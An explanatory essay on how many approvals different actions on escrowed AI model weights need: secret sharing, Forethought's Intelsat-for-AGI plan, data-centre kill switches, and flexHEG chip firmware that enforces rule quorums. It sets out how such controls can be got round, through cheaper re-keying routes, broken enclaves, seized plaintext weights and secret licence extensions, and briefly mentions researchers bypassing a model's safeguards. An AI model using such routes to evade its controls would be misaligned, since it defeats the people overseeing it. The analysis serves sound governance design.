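# Different quorum thresholds for different actions on escrowed AI weights

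## What escrowed weights are and which decisions their key holders make

Escrowed AI weights are model weights that a group of parties keeps encrypted under a key that no single party controls. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a readable copy and enough computers can run the model, alter it or pass it on. In ordinary escrow, a buyer and a seller leave money or a deed with a third party until both have met agreed conditions. For weights, cryptography can largely replace the third party. The group splits the decryption key into shares, gives one to each member (usually a state in the proposals considered here), and chooses how many members must combine their shares before anyone can read the weights.

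The key holders need a rule for decrypting the weights. They also have to decide who may use the model without having the weights, when to replace the key, whether to destroy the stored copy and whom to admit to the group. Mistakes in some of these decisions can do far more damage than mistakes in others, and some can't be undone, so there is a case for requiring a different number of approvals for each decision. But the decisions also affect one another. If the group can easily change its members or keys, it may be able to use that power to get around a strict rule for decryption.

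### Why states would want weights in escrow

Most governments that rely on frontier AI use models run by companies in the United States or China. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the US share of global AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. They argue that other states must choose between adopting foreign systems, which could be degraded or cut off, and falling behind without them. They think models with openly published weights help only in part, because some licences restrict use (Meta's Llama licence rules out most military applications) and security agencies will probably press developers to stop publishing weights once open models become dangerous enough. They propose a jointly built model with guaranteed access for members. Escrow would address part of the same worry for a model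 that someone else has built.

The worry became concrete in June 2026, when a US export control directive barred all foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, a US developer. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the directive arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. It applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for all users, including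 Americans.

The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department eased some of the limits on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that the restrictions came in a private letter and required US permission before any foreign national used the models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that allies can lose access to a frontier model overnight if Washington wishes.

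If a group of states had held Fable 5's weights in escrow, they would have had another way to access the model, provided that enough of them agreed to use it and that they could run it. The second condition is hard to meet. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that states keep lawfully obtained weights as a fallback, but adds that possession is necessary, not sufficient. For example, the developer Moonshot advises users of its open-weight model Kimi K3 to run it on at least sixty-four accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI computation.

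States that build a model together have a different reason for escrow, which is to stop one of them from seizing the model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a US-led project, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founding members, so that the United States could not simply take over the data centres and keep the AI. In the Fable 5 case, by contrast, escrow would have stopped one state from withholding the model. Preventing seizure favours requiring many approvals, while preventing a cut-off favours a number low enough that a few reluctant states cannot block the others.

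### Splitting the key

A modern cipher can encrypt a file of any size with a short key, typically 256 bits long. The encrypted weights can therefore be stored in many places, and keeping the model secret depends on keeping the key secret. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with the problem of protecting such a key. A single accident or act of sabotage can destroy a key kept in one well-guarded place, but every extra copy gives thieves and traitors another chance to expose it.

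Shamir illustrated the problem with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, this takes at least 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. (For nine people of whom six must attend, it takes 126 locks and 56 keys each.) Shamir's method instead gives each person one number, no longer than the secret itself.

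The method uses the fact that two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and in general *m* points fix a curve of degree *m* − 1. Suppose that three holders are to share the secret 4 so that any two can recover it. A dealer draws a random slope, here 3, and writes the line f(x) = 4 + 3x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. All arithmetic runs modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Holder 1 receives f(1) = 7 and holder 2 receives f(2) = 10. For holder 3 the line gives 13, which leaves a remainder of 2. Any two holders can now work out the slope and follow the line back to zero:

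| Holders who combine shares | Slope (modulo 11) | Secret f(0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 | 10 − 2·3 = 4 |
| 1 and 3 | (2 − 7)/2 = −5/2, which equals 6/2 = 3 | 7 − 3 = 4 |

One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through 7 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 7; if it were 1, the slope would be 6, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any slope. This depends on using remainders, because in ordinary whole numbers with a slope of zero or more, holder 1 could conclude that the secret is at most 7.

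A real key works the same way with larger numbers. The dealer picks a prime bigger than both the secret and the number of holders, and draws *m* − 1 random coefficients instead of one. If six of nine holders are required, the curve has degree five, and five holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key.

The dealer in this account sees the whole key, as does anyone who later rebuilds it. In Shamir's own example, a cheque-signing machine accepts three executives' cards, briefly rebuilds the key, and then destroys it. Later schemes remove the dealer. *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for several parties to fine-tune a model on data that stays encrypted, relies on a protocol in which the parties generate a joint key that none of them ever assembles. Any *t* of them can decrypt together, but no fewer, although the implementation that the paper measures requires all of them. The protocol can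 also convert encrypted data so that only one chosen recipient can read it.

An action's *threshold* is the number of holders who must approve it, written *m* of *n*. The *blocking number* is the smallest number of holders who can prevent the action by refusing. If *b* holders refuse, *n* − *b* remain, and the action fails if *n* − *b* is less than *m*. The blocking number is therefore *n* − *m* + 1. In the example modulo 11, it is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

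The examples from here on assume nine key holders, the number of founding members in Forethought's proposal, which would allow decryption only if two thirds of them agreed. Release takes six approvals, so four holders can block it. A lost share has the same effect as a refusal. With a six-of-nine threshold, the holders can still decrypt the weights after losing three shares, and the weights stay secure if five shares are stolen. Five of nine, which Shamir recommends for robustness, tolerates four lost shares and four stolen ones. Shamir noted that a suitable choice of the threshold *m* lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority stop it, without giving each member a veto that could paralyse the group.

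### Five actions

*Release* means decrypting the weights so that someone holds a plaintext copy. The recipient might be a single member state, a licensed company or the whole internet. No later vote can undo it. A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit it, update the safeguards or withdraw the model, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer can do none of this to a copy somebody has downloaded. Whoever has the copy can remove the safety mechanisms and redistribute the result without the developer knowing. Meta's licence forbade military use, but its models were reportedly put to military use anyway, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes as evidence that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public. A mistaken release can harm people in countries that had no vote on it, while a mistaken refusal harms members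 who needed the model but can ask again the following week.

*Inference access* is permission to send inputs to the model and receive outputs without receiving the weights. The group can withdraw it, and quickly, as the events of June 2026 showed, but nobody can recall outputs that users already have. A mistaken grant harms the victims of misuse until the group ends it, and a mistaken withdrawal harms users, as it harmed Fable 5's customers until 1 July. Some arrangements that sound like inference access amount to release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for partner states to share a frontier model. In one, users call the model directly over the network. In the other, the project transfers the model to a licensed body in each state, which then serves local users. Unless something prevents that body from reading the weights, the transfer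 gives it a plaintext copy.

*Re-keying* replaces the key or its shares, for the same or different holders. Shamir noted that a new random curve through the same secret yields new shares, and that shares stolen from an older curve do not combine with them. He recommended doing this often. A group can correct a bad re-keying with another as long as enough holders still have working shares. If the holders have erased their old shares and the new ones are faulty, the weights can't be recovered. An abusive re-keying most directly harms a state that receives no new share, because that state loses its say in all later decisions. A re-keying that also lowers the threshold endangers everyone a release could harm.

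*Destruction* makes the escrowed weights permanently unrecoverable. The developer may still keep its own copy or train a similar model, so a mistaken destruction mainly harms the states that were counting on the escrow as their fallback. A dispute could also lead key holders to destroy the weights deliberately. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers escrow as a way for the United States to make a promise of restraint in AI credible, by placing resources such as chips beyond its control. It notes, among other complications, that a country with powerful AI might steal the resources back and that whoever controls the escrow might destroy them. Failing to destroy the weights can also be a mistake, for example when an intruder has five shares and is close to getting a sixth.

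*Admission* gives a new member a key share or a vote. Under Shamir's method a new share is another point on the existing curve, so nobody else's share has to change. If six of nine becomes six of ten, the fraction of members who must approve a release falls from two thirds to three fifths, and the number needed to block one rises from four to five. A careless admission therefore hurts members in the minority, since four of them can no longer block a release. Expulsion is harder, because a share disappears only if the departing holder makes it inaccessible even to itself. Expelling a newcomer against its will therefore means re-keying everybody else.

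### Cryptographic and policy thresholds

Splitting one key gives one *cryptographic threshold*, a minimum number of shares that holds because fewer shares cannot reconstruct the key. This threshold controls only whether holders can rebuild the key. Six holders who rebuild it can publish the weights as easily as they can ask the model a single question. If the group wants to require five approvals for inference access and six for release, something other than the split key has to enforce the difference.

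A *policy threshold* is one that holds only because a device, a program or a treaty body enforces it. The controls on Fable 5 were of this kind. Anthropic was still technically able to serve its customers but stopped because the law required it to. Access for foreigners required the US government's approval, so the blocking number was one.

The usual candidate for a device to enforce quorum thresholds on escrowed weights is a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor that runs code the processor's owner cannot read or alter. The processor measures the program it has loaded and signs a statement of the result, called an *attestation*. Key holders can inspect the program beforehand, compare it with the attestation and, if the two match, send their share of the key to the enclave over an encrypted channel. Inside the enclave, the program rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and answers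 queries without releasing the weights. Its code can then require a different number of approvals for each action, such as five to add a user, six to export the weights and seven to add a member.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of the field, treats this use of enclaves as hypothetical and calls for proof-of-concept demonstrations. Cryptography could in principle replace the enclave by running the model while its weights remain split or encrypted, but the survey puts the slowdown at about a hundredfold even for the best methods it found. It also reports only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. Once an enclave holds the rebuilt key, anyone who can break the enclave can get the weights without meeting the cryptographic threshold. If the machine is in one member's territory and that member can open it, that member can then release the weights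 without any approvals.

### The cheapest route

The threshold that a treaty writes beside an action can therefore differ from the number of holders who can bring about its result. The *effective threshold* of a result is the fewest approvals that achieve it by any route, direct or indirect. Where a route has several steps, the same holders can approve each one, so the route costs as many approvals as its most demanding step. With *m* for the threshold of a step:

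effective threshold = the minimum, over all routes, of the largest *m* on the route

Suppose that the nine holders use an enclave that requires six approvals to release the weights but only five to re-key, because they consider re-keying routine maintenance. Five holders who want a release can vote to re-key with a release threshold of three, and then release the weights. This route needs only five approvals, the larger of five and three, so the effective release threshold is five instead of six. Blocking a release therefore takes 9 − 5 + 1 = 5 holders, and the four who believed they could stop one cannot.

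A lower threshold for admitting members can create a similar loophole. If five approvals are enough to admit a member, five holders can admit a tenth state that agrees with them and so reach six votes. This works if a program or a treaty body counts the votes. It fails if Shamir's method alone enforces the threshold, because five points do not determine a curve of degree five, so five holders cannot compute a tenth share.

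Cryptography gives no such protection against destruction. If four of the nine holders erase their shares, the remaining five can never rebuild the key. A rule requiring eight approvals for destruction would not prevent this, because the four could erase their shares without approval. The number of holders needed to destroy the escrow this way is the blocking number for release, *n* − *m* + 1. A group that raised the release threshold from six approvals to eight, to make release safer, would cut the number of holders needed to destroy the weights from four to two.

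## Intelsat for AGI: voting shares and key shares that do not match

Forethought's plan for a US-led AI project uses both a policy threshold and a cryptographic one. Member countries would vote on what to do with the models, and nine founding members would each hold a part of the encrypted weights. Countries would get votes in proportion to what they invest, but each founder's part of the weights would count equally. So six other founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, even though it could block any vote to release them.

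Forethought calls the plan Intelsat for AGI (artificial general intelligence), after the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The founders would include the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would also be founders because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan could join later. Leaving it out of the founding group makes Chinese membership more likely. Other countries and large companies could also buy a stake. Member countries would need the project's approval to train very large models of their own, and the project would pay one or more companies to build AGI.

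### Who wins a vote

The United States would own 52 percent of the project. The other eight founders would own 15 percent, which must be their combined total because eight stakes of 15 percent would come to 120 percent. If they split it evenly, each would own just under 1.9 percent. The project would sell 23 percent in stages to later members and reserve 10 percent for countries in good standing, those that have neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked a member. Companies could own equity but would get no votes for it.

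Most decisions take a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions take two thirds. The draft treaty lists nine of these:

- choosing the company that builds AGI
- limiting what goes into the model's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave
- deploying a model
- releasing its weights
- passing intellectual property to companies
- excluding a willing applicant
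- ruling on whether a country is in good standing
- enforcing the project's agreements
- amending the treaty

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the plan and its companion papers, explains why the list is short. Forethought thinks that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions for the project to bring most of its benefits, and that the plan is more feasible and less bureaucratic if the United States runs everything else. The plan therefore depends heavily on the list being complete.

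The original Intelsat also had several voting thresholds. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's first agreement, signed in 1964. Under it, the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decisions needed the US votes plus another 12.5 percent, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 percent between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

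Intelsat for AGI keeps the supermajority but drops the 60-day rule, which seems right for releasing weights. A delayed satellite launch costs money every week, so there is a reason to let the threshold fall. But if the threshold for releasing weights fell with time, countries that wanted a release could wait out the ones that didn't.

If the two-thirds threshold is counted against all the equity, the United States needs 14.7 percentage points beyond its own 52% to pass a major decision. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, so the founders could pass one by themselves only if all nine agreed, and they would clear the threshold by a third of a point. If any of the eight refused, the United States would need votes from later members.

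Forethought doesn't specify whether unsold or non-voting equity counts toward the total, and the US position changes a lot with the answer:

| Equity that counts toward the total | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| 90 points (without the equity reserved for countries in good standing) | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| 77 points (without the equity for later members) | 67.5% | None |
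| 67 points (the founders' equity only) | 77.6% | None |

Later members would own nothing when the project opened. Unless the total included unsold equity, one of the last two rows would apply, and the United States could pass major decisions alone. This could also happen years later if companies bought all 23 points, because companies have no votes.

The plan's summary guards against this by requiring agreement from two thirds of the founders (six of nine) as well as two thirds of the votes, so the United States needs five other founders however large its share is. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission is probably an oversight, since Forethought describes the draft as spelling out the same proposal. Under the draft, even with all 100 points counted, the United States and a few later members with 14.7 points between them could vote to release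 the weights over the objections of the other eight founders.

### Who can decrypt the weights

Key shares follow a simpler rule than votes, under which any six founders together can decrypt the weights. Forethought wants to split the weights this way only "if technically feasible". A footnote in the plan's newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's method or something similar.

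Nine founders can form 84 different groups of six, and 28 of those groups leave out the United States. Together, the six founders in such a group own at most 15 percent of the project, or 11.25 percent if the eight smaller founders have equal stakes. The United States can defeat a release vote alone, but it would need three other founders to block a decryption.

The summary's voting rule fits the key rule in one respect, because any group of countries that wins a release vote includes six founders, who can carry it out. The draft treaty's rule does not guarantee this. If the United States won a release vote against the other eight founders, it would have one part of the weights and need five of its opponents to contribute theirs.

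Neither version stops six founders from decrypting the weights without a vote. They would be breaking the treaty, but enforcement is a major decision, so the United States might need other countries' votes to punish them. The plan is ambiguous about whether the founders hold shares of a key or of the weights themselves. If they hold shares of a key, the six would also need a copy of the encrypted file. If they hold shares of the weights, six shares are enough, because each share in Shamir's method is as large as the original. The difference may not matter much, since half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States and the six could probably find a copy on their own territory.

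Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues against giving every country one vote. About a hundred smaller countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States, which would make the United States less likely to join. The same objection applies to the key rule, under which New Zealand's key share counts as much as the US share.

The project could instead distribute key shares in proportion to equity. Shamir's method allows this, because a holder can receive several points on the curve. Suppose the project creates 100 shares, requires 67 of them, and gives 52 to the United States. The United States still can't decrypt alone, and now the other members can't decrypt without it, because they hold only 48 shares. But for the same reason, the United States can make the weights unrecoverable by erasing its shares. Equal shares avoid that,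 and they suit Forethought's purpose of guarding against a US takeover, since the United States is also the largest shareholder. With equal shares, though, the United States has to trust eight allies not to decrypt the weights behind its back, and Forethought doesn't discuss whether it would accept that.

### Re-keying, destruction and admission

Re-keying and destruction are not on the list of major decisions, so on a literal reading of the plan they are ordinary decisions, which the United States can make alone. Amending the treaty takes two thirds, but that threshold wouldn't apply to changing who holds the key parts or how many of them decryption requires, because the draft treaty doesn't contain the key rule. The founders would have to write the rule into the treaty for the threshold to apply.

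If the project has already encrypted a model, a US order to re-key it would achieve little by itself. Issuing new shares of a key, or moving the weights to a new key, requires the key parts held by six founders, and the United States holds only one. Four founders who distrusted the order could block it by refusing. They would have good reason to examine any such order closely, because a re-keying that puts enough new shares in the wrong hands amounts to a release. But they might treat it as routine maintenance and comply.

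A US order about a new model could achieve much more. The project would train a series of models, and the weights of each one would start out in plaintext in the data centre that trained it, before anyone held shares of its key. If the United States used its majority to tell the company to delay the encryption, or to give the United States six of the nine shares, the other founders could not stop it by withholding key shares, though they could still block a deployment vote if they had enough votes. The choice of who receives the shares of each new model's key therefore needs to be a major decision, even if routine changes to existing shares do not.

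The vote matters even less for destruction, because any four founders can make the weights unrecoverable by erasing their parts of the key. If the smaller founders held equal stakes, four of them would own only 7.5 percent of the project. The United States, with 52 percent, could order destruction but not carry it out alone. It would have to persuade three other founders to erase their parts too, or get every copy of the encrypted weights deleted, including those abroad.

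The plan admits any country that offers the investment and accepts the rules, unless two thirds of the votes exclude it. If all equity counts toward the total, the United States can't exclude an applicant by itself, and nobody can exclude one that the United States wants. New members get votes but no part of the weights, so five founders could not reach the required six by admitting a friendly tenth country. The plan has no procedure for adding a founder.

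The draft treaty is an interim arrangement that members must replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat also replaced its interim arrangement, with an agreement that took effect in 1973 and capped the US vote at 40 percent. New voting shares would not change who can decrypt the weights, because the nine founders would keep that power until at least six of them cooperated in a re-keying.

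### Running a model and switching it off

Forethought does not explain how a deployed model would run if decryption needs six founders. A model's weights normally have to be unencrypted in the memory of the chips that run it. Six founders could approve the request each time a server loads the model, but a large service starts and restarts servers too often for people to realistically check each request. More likely, the six would approve once and the data centre would keep the key or a decrypted copy.

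Half of the data centres would be in the United States, so unless secure enclaves held the key and resisted tampering, the US government could seize the weights of a running model without anyone else's key share. The key rule therefore protects a model in storage, for example between the end of training and the vote to deploy it, but gives much less protection to a model in use. Training has the same problem, because the weights are normally in plaintext throughout, including when the project first creates AGI, which is when Forethought fears a US takeover.

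Forethought's other protection against a US takeover is a set of kill switches in the data centres, which the leaders of all the founding members could use. The switches could partly make up for the weakness of the encryption, because cutting the power to a data centre clears the working memory of its chips. If the data centre has never saved the key or the decrypted weights to disk, whoever seized the building would have only encrypted files, and the United States would still have only one of the six parts it needs. A leader would have to trigger the switch before the people in the building disconnected it.

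The wording doesn't specify whether any one founder could use the switches or all nine would have to act together. If all nine had to agree, the United States could refuse, making the switches useless against the country they are meant to restrain. If one founder were enough, the switches would work against the United States, but any government could halt the project by mistake or under pressure, and an intruder would need to break into only one of nine systems. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, so a false alarm could be expensive. Still, some other custody systems let one party stop an operation that several must approve, and people can usually restart a data centre but can't take back released weights. Any threshold from one to eight would let the other founders act despite a US refusal.

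It is also unclear whether a founder could switch off every data centre or only those on its own territory. To counter a US takeover, a founder would need to be able to switch off the data centres in the US.

Forethought acknowledges in a footnote to the newsletter edition that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the switches. It credits an alternative to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. Each founder could then act without anyone else's approval, but only on its own chips. If the United States owned half of the chips, the other eight founders could at most halve the project's computing capacity. That would make defection less attractive but wouldn't prevent it. Destroying chips is also permanent, so a founder that reacted to a false alarm would lose its investment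 in them.

### Objections and the author's doubts

Will MacAskill, the Forethought philosopher who developed the plan, shared it as work in progress that he doesn't expect to continue, and he thinks many of the details are wrong. Since first writing it, he has become less sure that an international AGI project is desirable at all. He now thinks it is more likely that a rapid acceleration driven by better software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI do what its developers intend.

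In the 80,000 Hours interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), host Rob Wiblin said some readers had called the plan dystopian, because a US-led project that had to get rid of its competitors looked to them like a perfect way to set up a seizure of power. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension" and called it the main worry about such a project. He defended the plan by arguing that a world that built such a project would probably otherwise have had a US-only one. He argued that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during the transition to advanced AI, while five are unlikely to do so together. He also expects several countries writing an AI's constitution together to insist that the AI refuse to help any leader stage a coup at home.

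That last argument works only if the other countries have a say over the constitution, which the plan gives them by making limits on it a major decision. Under the summary's rule they have that say, because the United States must win over five other founders. Under the draft treaty, if the total leaves out unsold equity, the United States could decide the first models' constitution alone. Four of the other founders could withhold their parts of the weights and refuse to decrypt a finished model they disliked, but they couldn't change what the company had already trained it to do.

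## Updatable rules on AI chips: separate quorums for changing and extending them

Forethought's key rule protects weights in storage but gives little protection once a data centre has decrypted them to run the model. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a proposed security system for AI chips, could add some protection at that stage. Each chip would have a small companion processor that checks the chip's work against rules, and several governments would have to sign any change to those rules. The proposal sets one quorum for changing the rules and another for keeping the current ones in force. The same distinction matters when a group grants or withdraws inference access.

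The concept came from David Dalrymple, an AI alignment researcher. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), called for firmware (a device's built-in, low-level software) that several parties control together and renew through periodic broadcasts. ARIA, a British government research funder, then commissioned a three-part study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, and two longer reports cover the engineering and the international politics.

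### How a chip checks approvals

A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and the *guarantee processor*, a small computer through which all of the chip's data and instructions pass. If sensors detected a break-in, a mechanism would wipe the secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. The guarantee processor could encrypt data so that only a particular other chip can decrypt it. A developer could therefore send a model to chips in another country, and that country's government could run it in private but couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards. An escrow group could do the same for its members.

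The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give pseudocode for checking whether *k* of *n* parties have approved a new version:

1. The processor computes a hash of the new firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit.
2. It takes the signatures that arrived with the firmware one at a time and looks up each signer in a stored list of authorised parties. It skips anyone who isn't on the list.
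3. It skips any signer it has already counted, so nobody can vote twice.
4. It uses the signer's public key to check the signature against the fingerprint, and adds the signer to the count if the two match.
5. It installs the update once the count reaches *k*. If the signatures run out before then, it rejects the update.

Suppose *k* is six and an update arrives with seven signatures, including one from an outsider and one duplicate. Only five count, so the update fails.

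Six signatures approve one exact piece of firmware, whereas a key rebuilt from shares works for any purpose. Signatures also identify the signers, while a rebuilt key is the same whichever six holders rebuilt it. But the quorum here is a policy threshold, because someone who defeats the enclosure can skip the signature check.

No one has shown that such a system can withstand attacks by a government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of these mechanisms, cites a description of remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven". Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the system built in would displace other chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. Adding the system to existing chips would be faster but less secure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running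 for years with limited guarantees or none. This is a serious gap in a scheme to regulate all AI development, but it matters less to an escrow group, which could encrypt its weights so that only protected chips can read them. Older chips would then matter only if an unencrypted copy leaked.

### Lower quorums for smaller changes

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the number of signatures required could depend on the type of update. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a parameter within a specified range might take a smaller majority. An update could also change who may approve later updates and how many signatures those updates need.

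For example, the nine key holders might give each member a daily allowance of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Five holders could set the allowance between one million and ten million tokens, but raising it above ten million would require six. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which a signed licence carries a budget and an expiry date, and the hardware enforces a cap that no licence can exceed. The budget has to be in units the hardware can measure, such as tokens, running time or arithmetic operations. A cap like this limits the damage from a mistake by the smaller quorum.

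The arrangement fails if the smaller quorum can change the approval rules. If five holders could lower the release threshold below six or add authorised signers, they would have the same loopholes that arise when re-keying or admitting new holders takes a smaller quorum than release. The allowed range for the release threshold therefore has to start at six, and changes to the list of signers also need at least six signatures.

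In his 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple argued that the system should have "a quorum to change the quorum". One government or a few could then start the scheme and add others later without making new chips.

To avoid the same loophole, the quorum for changing thresholds has to be at least as high as the highest threshold it protects. Raising a threshold can be abused too. If six holders can change any threshold, they can pass a rule they like and then raise the quorum for changes to nine. The other three then can't undo the rule unless all six agree. The group could prevent this by requiring at least as many approvals for any increase as the new threshold. Raising the quorum for changes from six to nine would then take all nine holders.

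### Unanimous changes and majority extensions

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a basic configuration for rules that governments set together. Every approver must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, for example three months, and users must then install a newer one. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

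The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, and the manufacturer would put their public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly. Smaller states could share a seat. For example, four large states might each hold a seat while five smaller ones share a fifth and decide its vote by majority. A rule change would then need all four large states and three of the smaller ones, so any one large state or any three smaller ones could block it.

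Aarne and Petrie want unanimity because a majority could use the rules against a minority. The majority might slow down a type of chip or model that one rival depends on, or put pressure on the leading AI developer to share its technology. But under unanimity, no rule can be stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept, and each additional approver makes agreement slower. Unanimity also applies to security fixes, because the chip checks signatures the same way whatever the update does. A state that secretly found a flaw in the system could refuse to sign the repair and remain the only one able to ignore the rules.

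They also consider a system in which a rule change needs *k* of *n* votes. They write that a major state would want at least *n* − *k* votes, which they describe as enough to block new rules alone, but blocking actually takes *n* − *k* + 1. With nine votes and a threshold of six, a state with three votes leaves six for everyone else, which is enough to pass a rule, so the state needs four votes to block it.

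Versions expire because otherwise an owner could avoid stricter rules by never installing them. After a deadline tracked by an onboard clock, the chip would lock down or fall back to more restrictive rules. But if every new version requires unanimity, a single approver could refuse to sign the next one and wait for the current one to lapse, which would shut down everybody's chips. This would be especially dangerous if the approver had found a way to keep its own chips running. Letting a majority extend the current version takes away that power while leaving each approver its veto over changes.

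### How many refusals end access

The number of holders who can extend a permission also fixes the number who can end it. Suppose that a permission expires unless *r* of the *n* holders renew it. The number of refusals that ends it is then the blocking number for a renewal:

refusals that end access = *n* − *r* + 1

Petrie and colleagues mention operating licences for chips that need a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority or from all of them. For nine holders these options give:

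| Signatures that renew access | Refusals that end access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Any one holder can keep access going |
| 5 | 5 | A majority can keep access going or end it |
| 9 | 1 | Any one holder can end access |

The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, which is ten here. Making access harder to cut off therefore also makes it easier for a few holders to keep a dangerous permission in force. Aarne and Petrie use the single-signature option to guard against abuse, since all the governments would have to agree before they could disable anyone's chips.

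The group can't get around this by adding a separate vote to stop access. A chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block an order to stop, so Petrie and colleagues regard refusing renewal as the only reliable way to stop access. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop access directly, as Anthropic did when it shut off Fable 5 for everyone. When the user owns the chips, the renewal threshold determines how many members it takes to withdraw access.

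It also matters whether users can vote on their own access. If one of the nine holders is the user and a single signature is enough, it can renew its own licence forever, and the other eight can't stop it. If five signatures are required, it needs four other holders to sign, so any five of the other eight can cut it off. Petrie and colleagues raise a related concern that permanent approvals could undermine international rules if individual states could grant them to themselves.

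A holder that fails to sign has the same effect as one that refuses. If all nine holders must sign, one that loses its signing key, suffers a cyberattack or is slow to get a minister's approval ends access for everyone.

Access also continues until the current licence expires, so if the holders refuse further licences the day after issuing a three-month one, the user keeps access for almost three months. Shorter licences reduce the delay but mean more work for operators. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a link that physically lets data flow only one way, so that even a secure data centre could receive them often without risking a leak. Dalrymple wants policies that can change about every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency.

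The chips need a trustworthy clock for this to work. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the chips counted processor cycles instead, an owner could leave them idle and use the saved time after the licence should have lapsed. The firmware should also cap the length of an extension. Otherwise five holders could sign a fifty-year extension, and even if all nine later refused further extensions, they could not end it early.

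### Secret extensions

Aarne and Petrie point out that if extensions are easy to sign, an approver can use one to avoid a rule change. Suppose new evidence of danger persuades every approver to sign stricter rules. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old version and installs it in some of its own data centres, while everyone else follows the new rules. The chips in those data centres keep running under the old rules, because the extension is valid and they have no information about the newer version.

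The number of holders who have to break their word depends on both quorums. Suppose that *u* of the nine sign the new rules and *r* signatures are needed to extend the old ones. The 9 − *u* holders who never signed the new rules can extend the old ones without breaking their word, so at least *u* + *r* − 9 holders must sign both. If all nine sign the change and extending takes five signatures, at least five holders must break their word. If only six sign the change, the minimum falls to two. If an extension takes only one signature, a single dishonest holder can extend the old rules after a unanimous change, and any of the three holders who didn't sign can do so after a six-vote change without breaking their word.

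A higher extension quorum makes secret extensions harder but shutdowns easier. Aarne and Petrie give the example of three approvers, two of whom must sign an extension. Two of them could refuse together, threaten to shut down everyone's chips and make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome this, because it would give a group leverage to demand a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or stronger safety measures. With nine holders and a quorum of five, a secret extension and a shutdown each take five holders. Any other quorum lowers one of those numbers.

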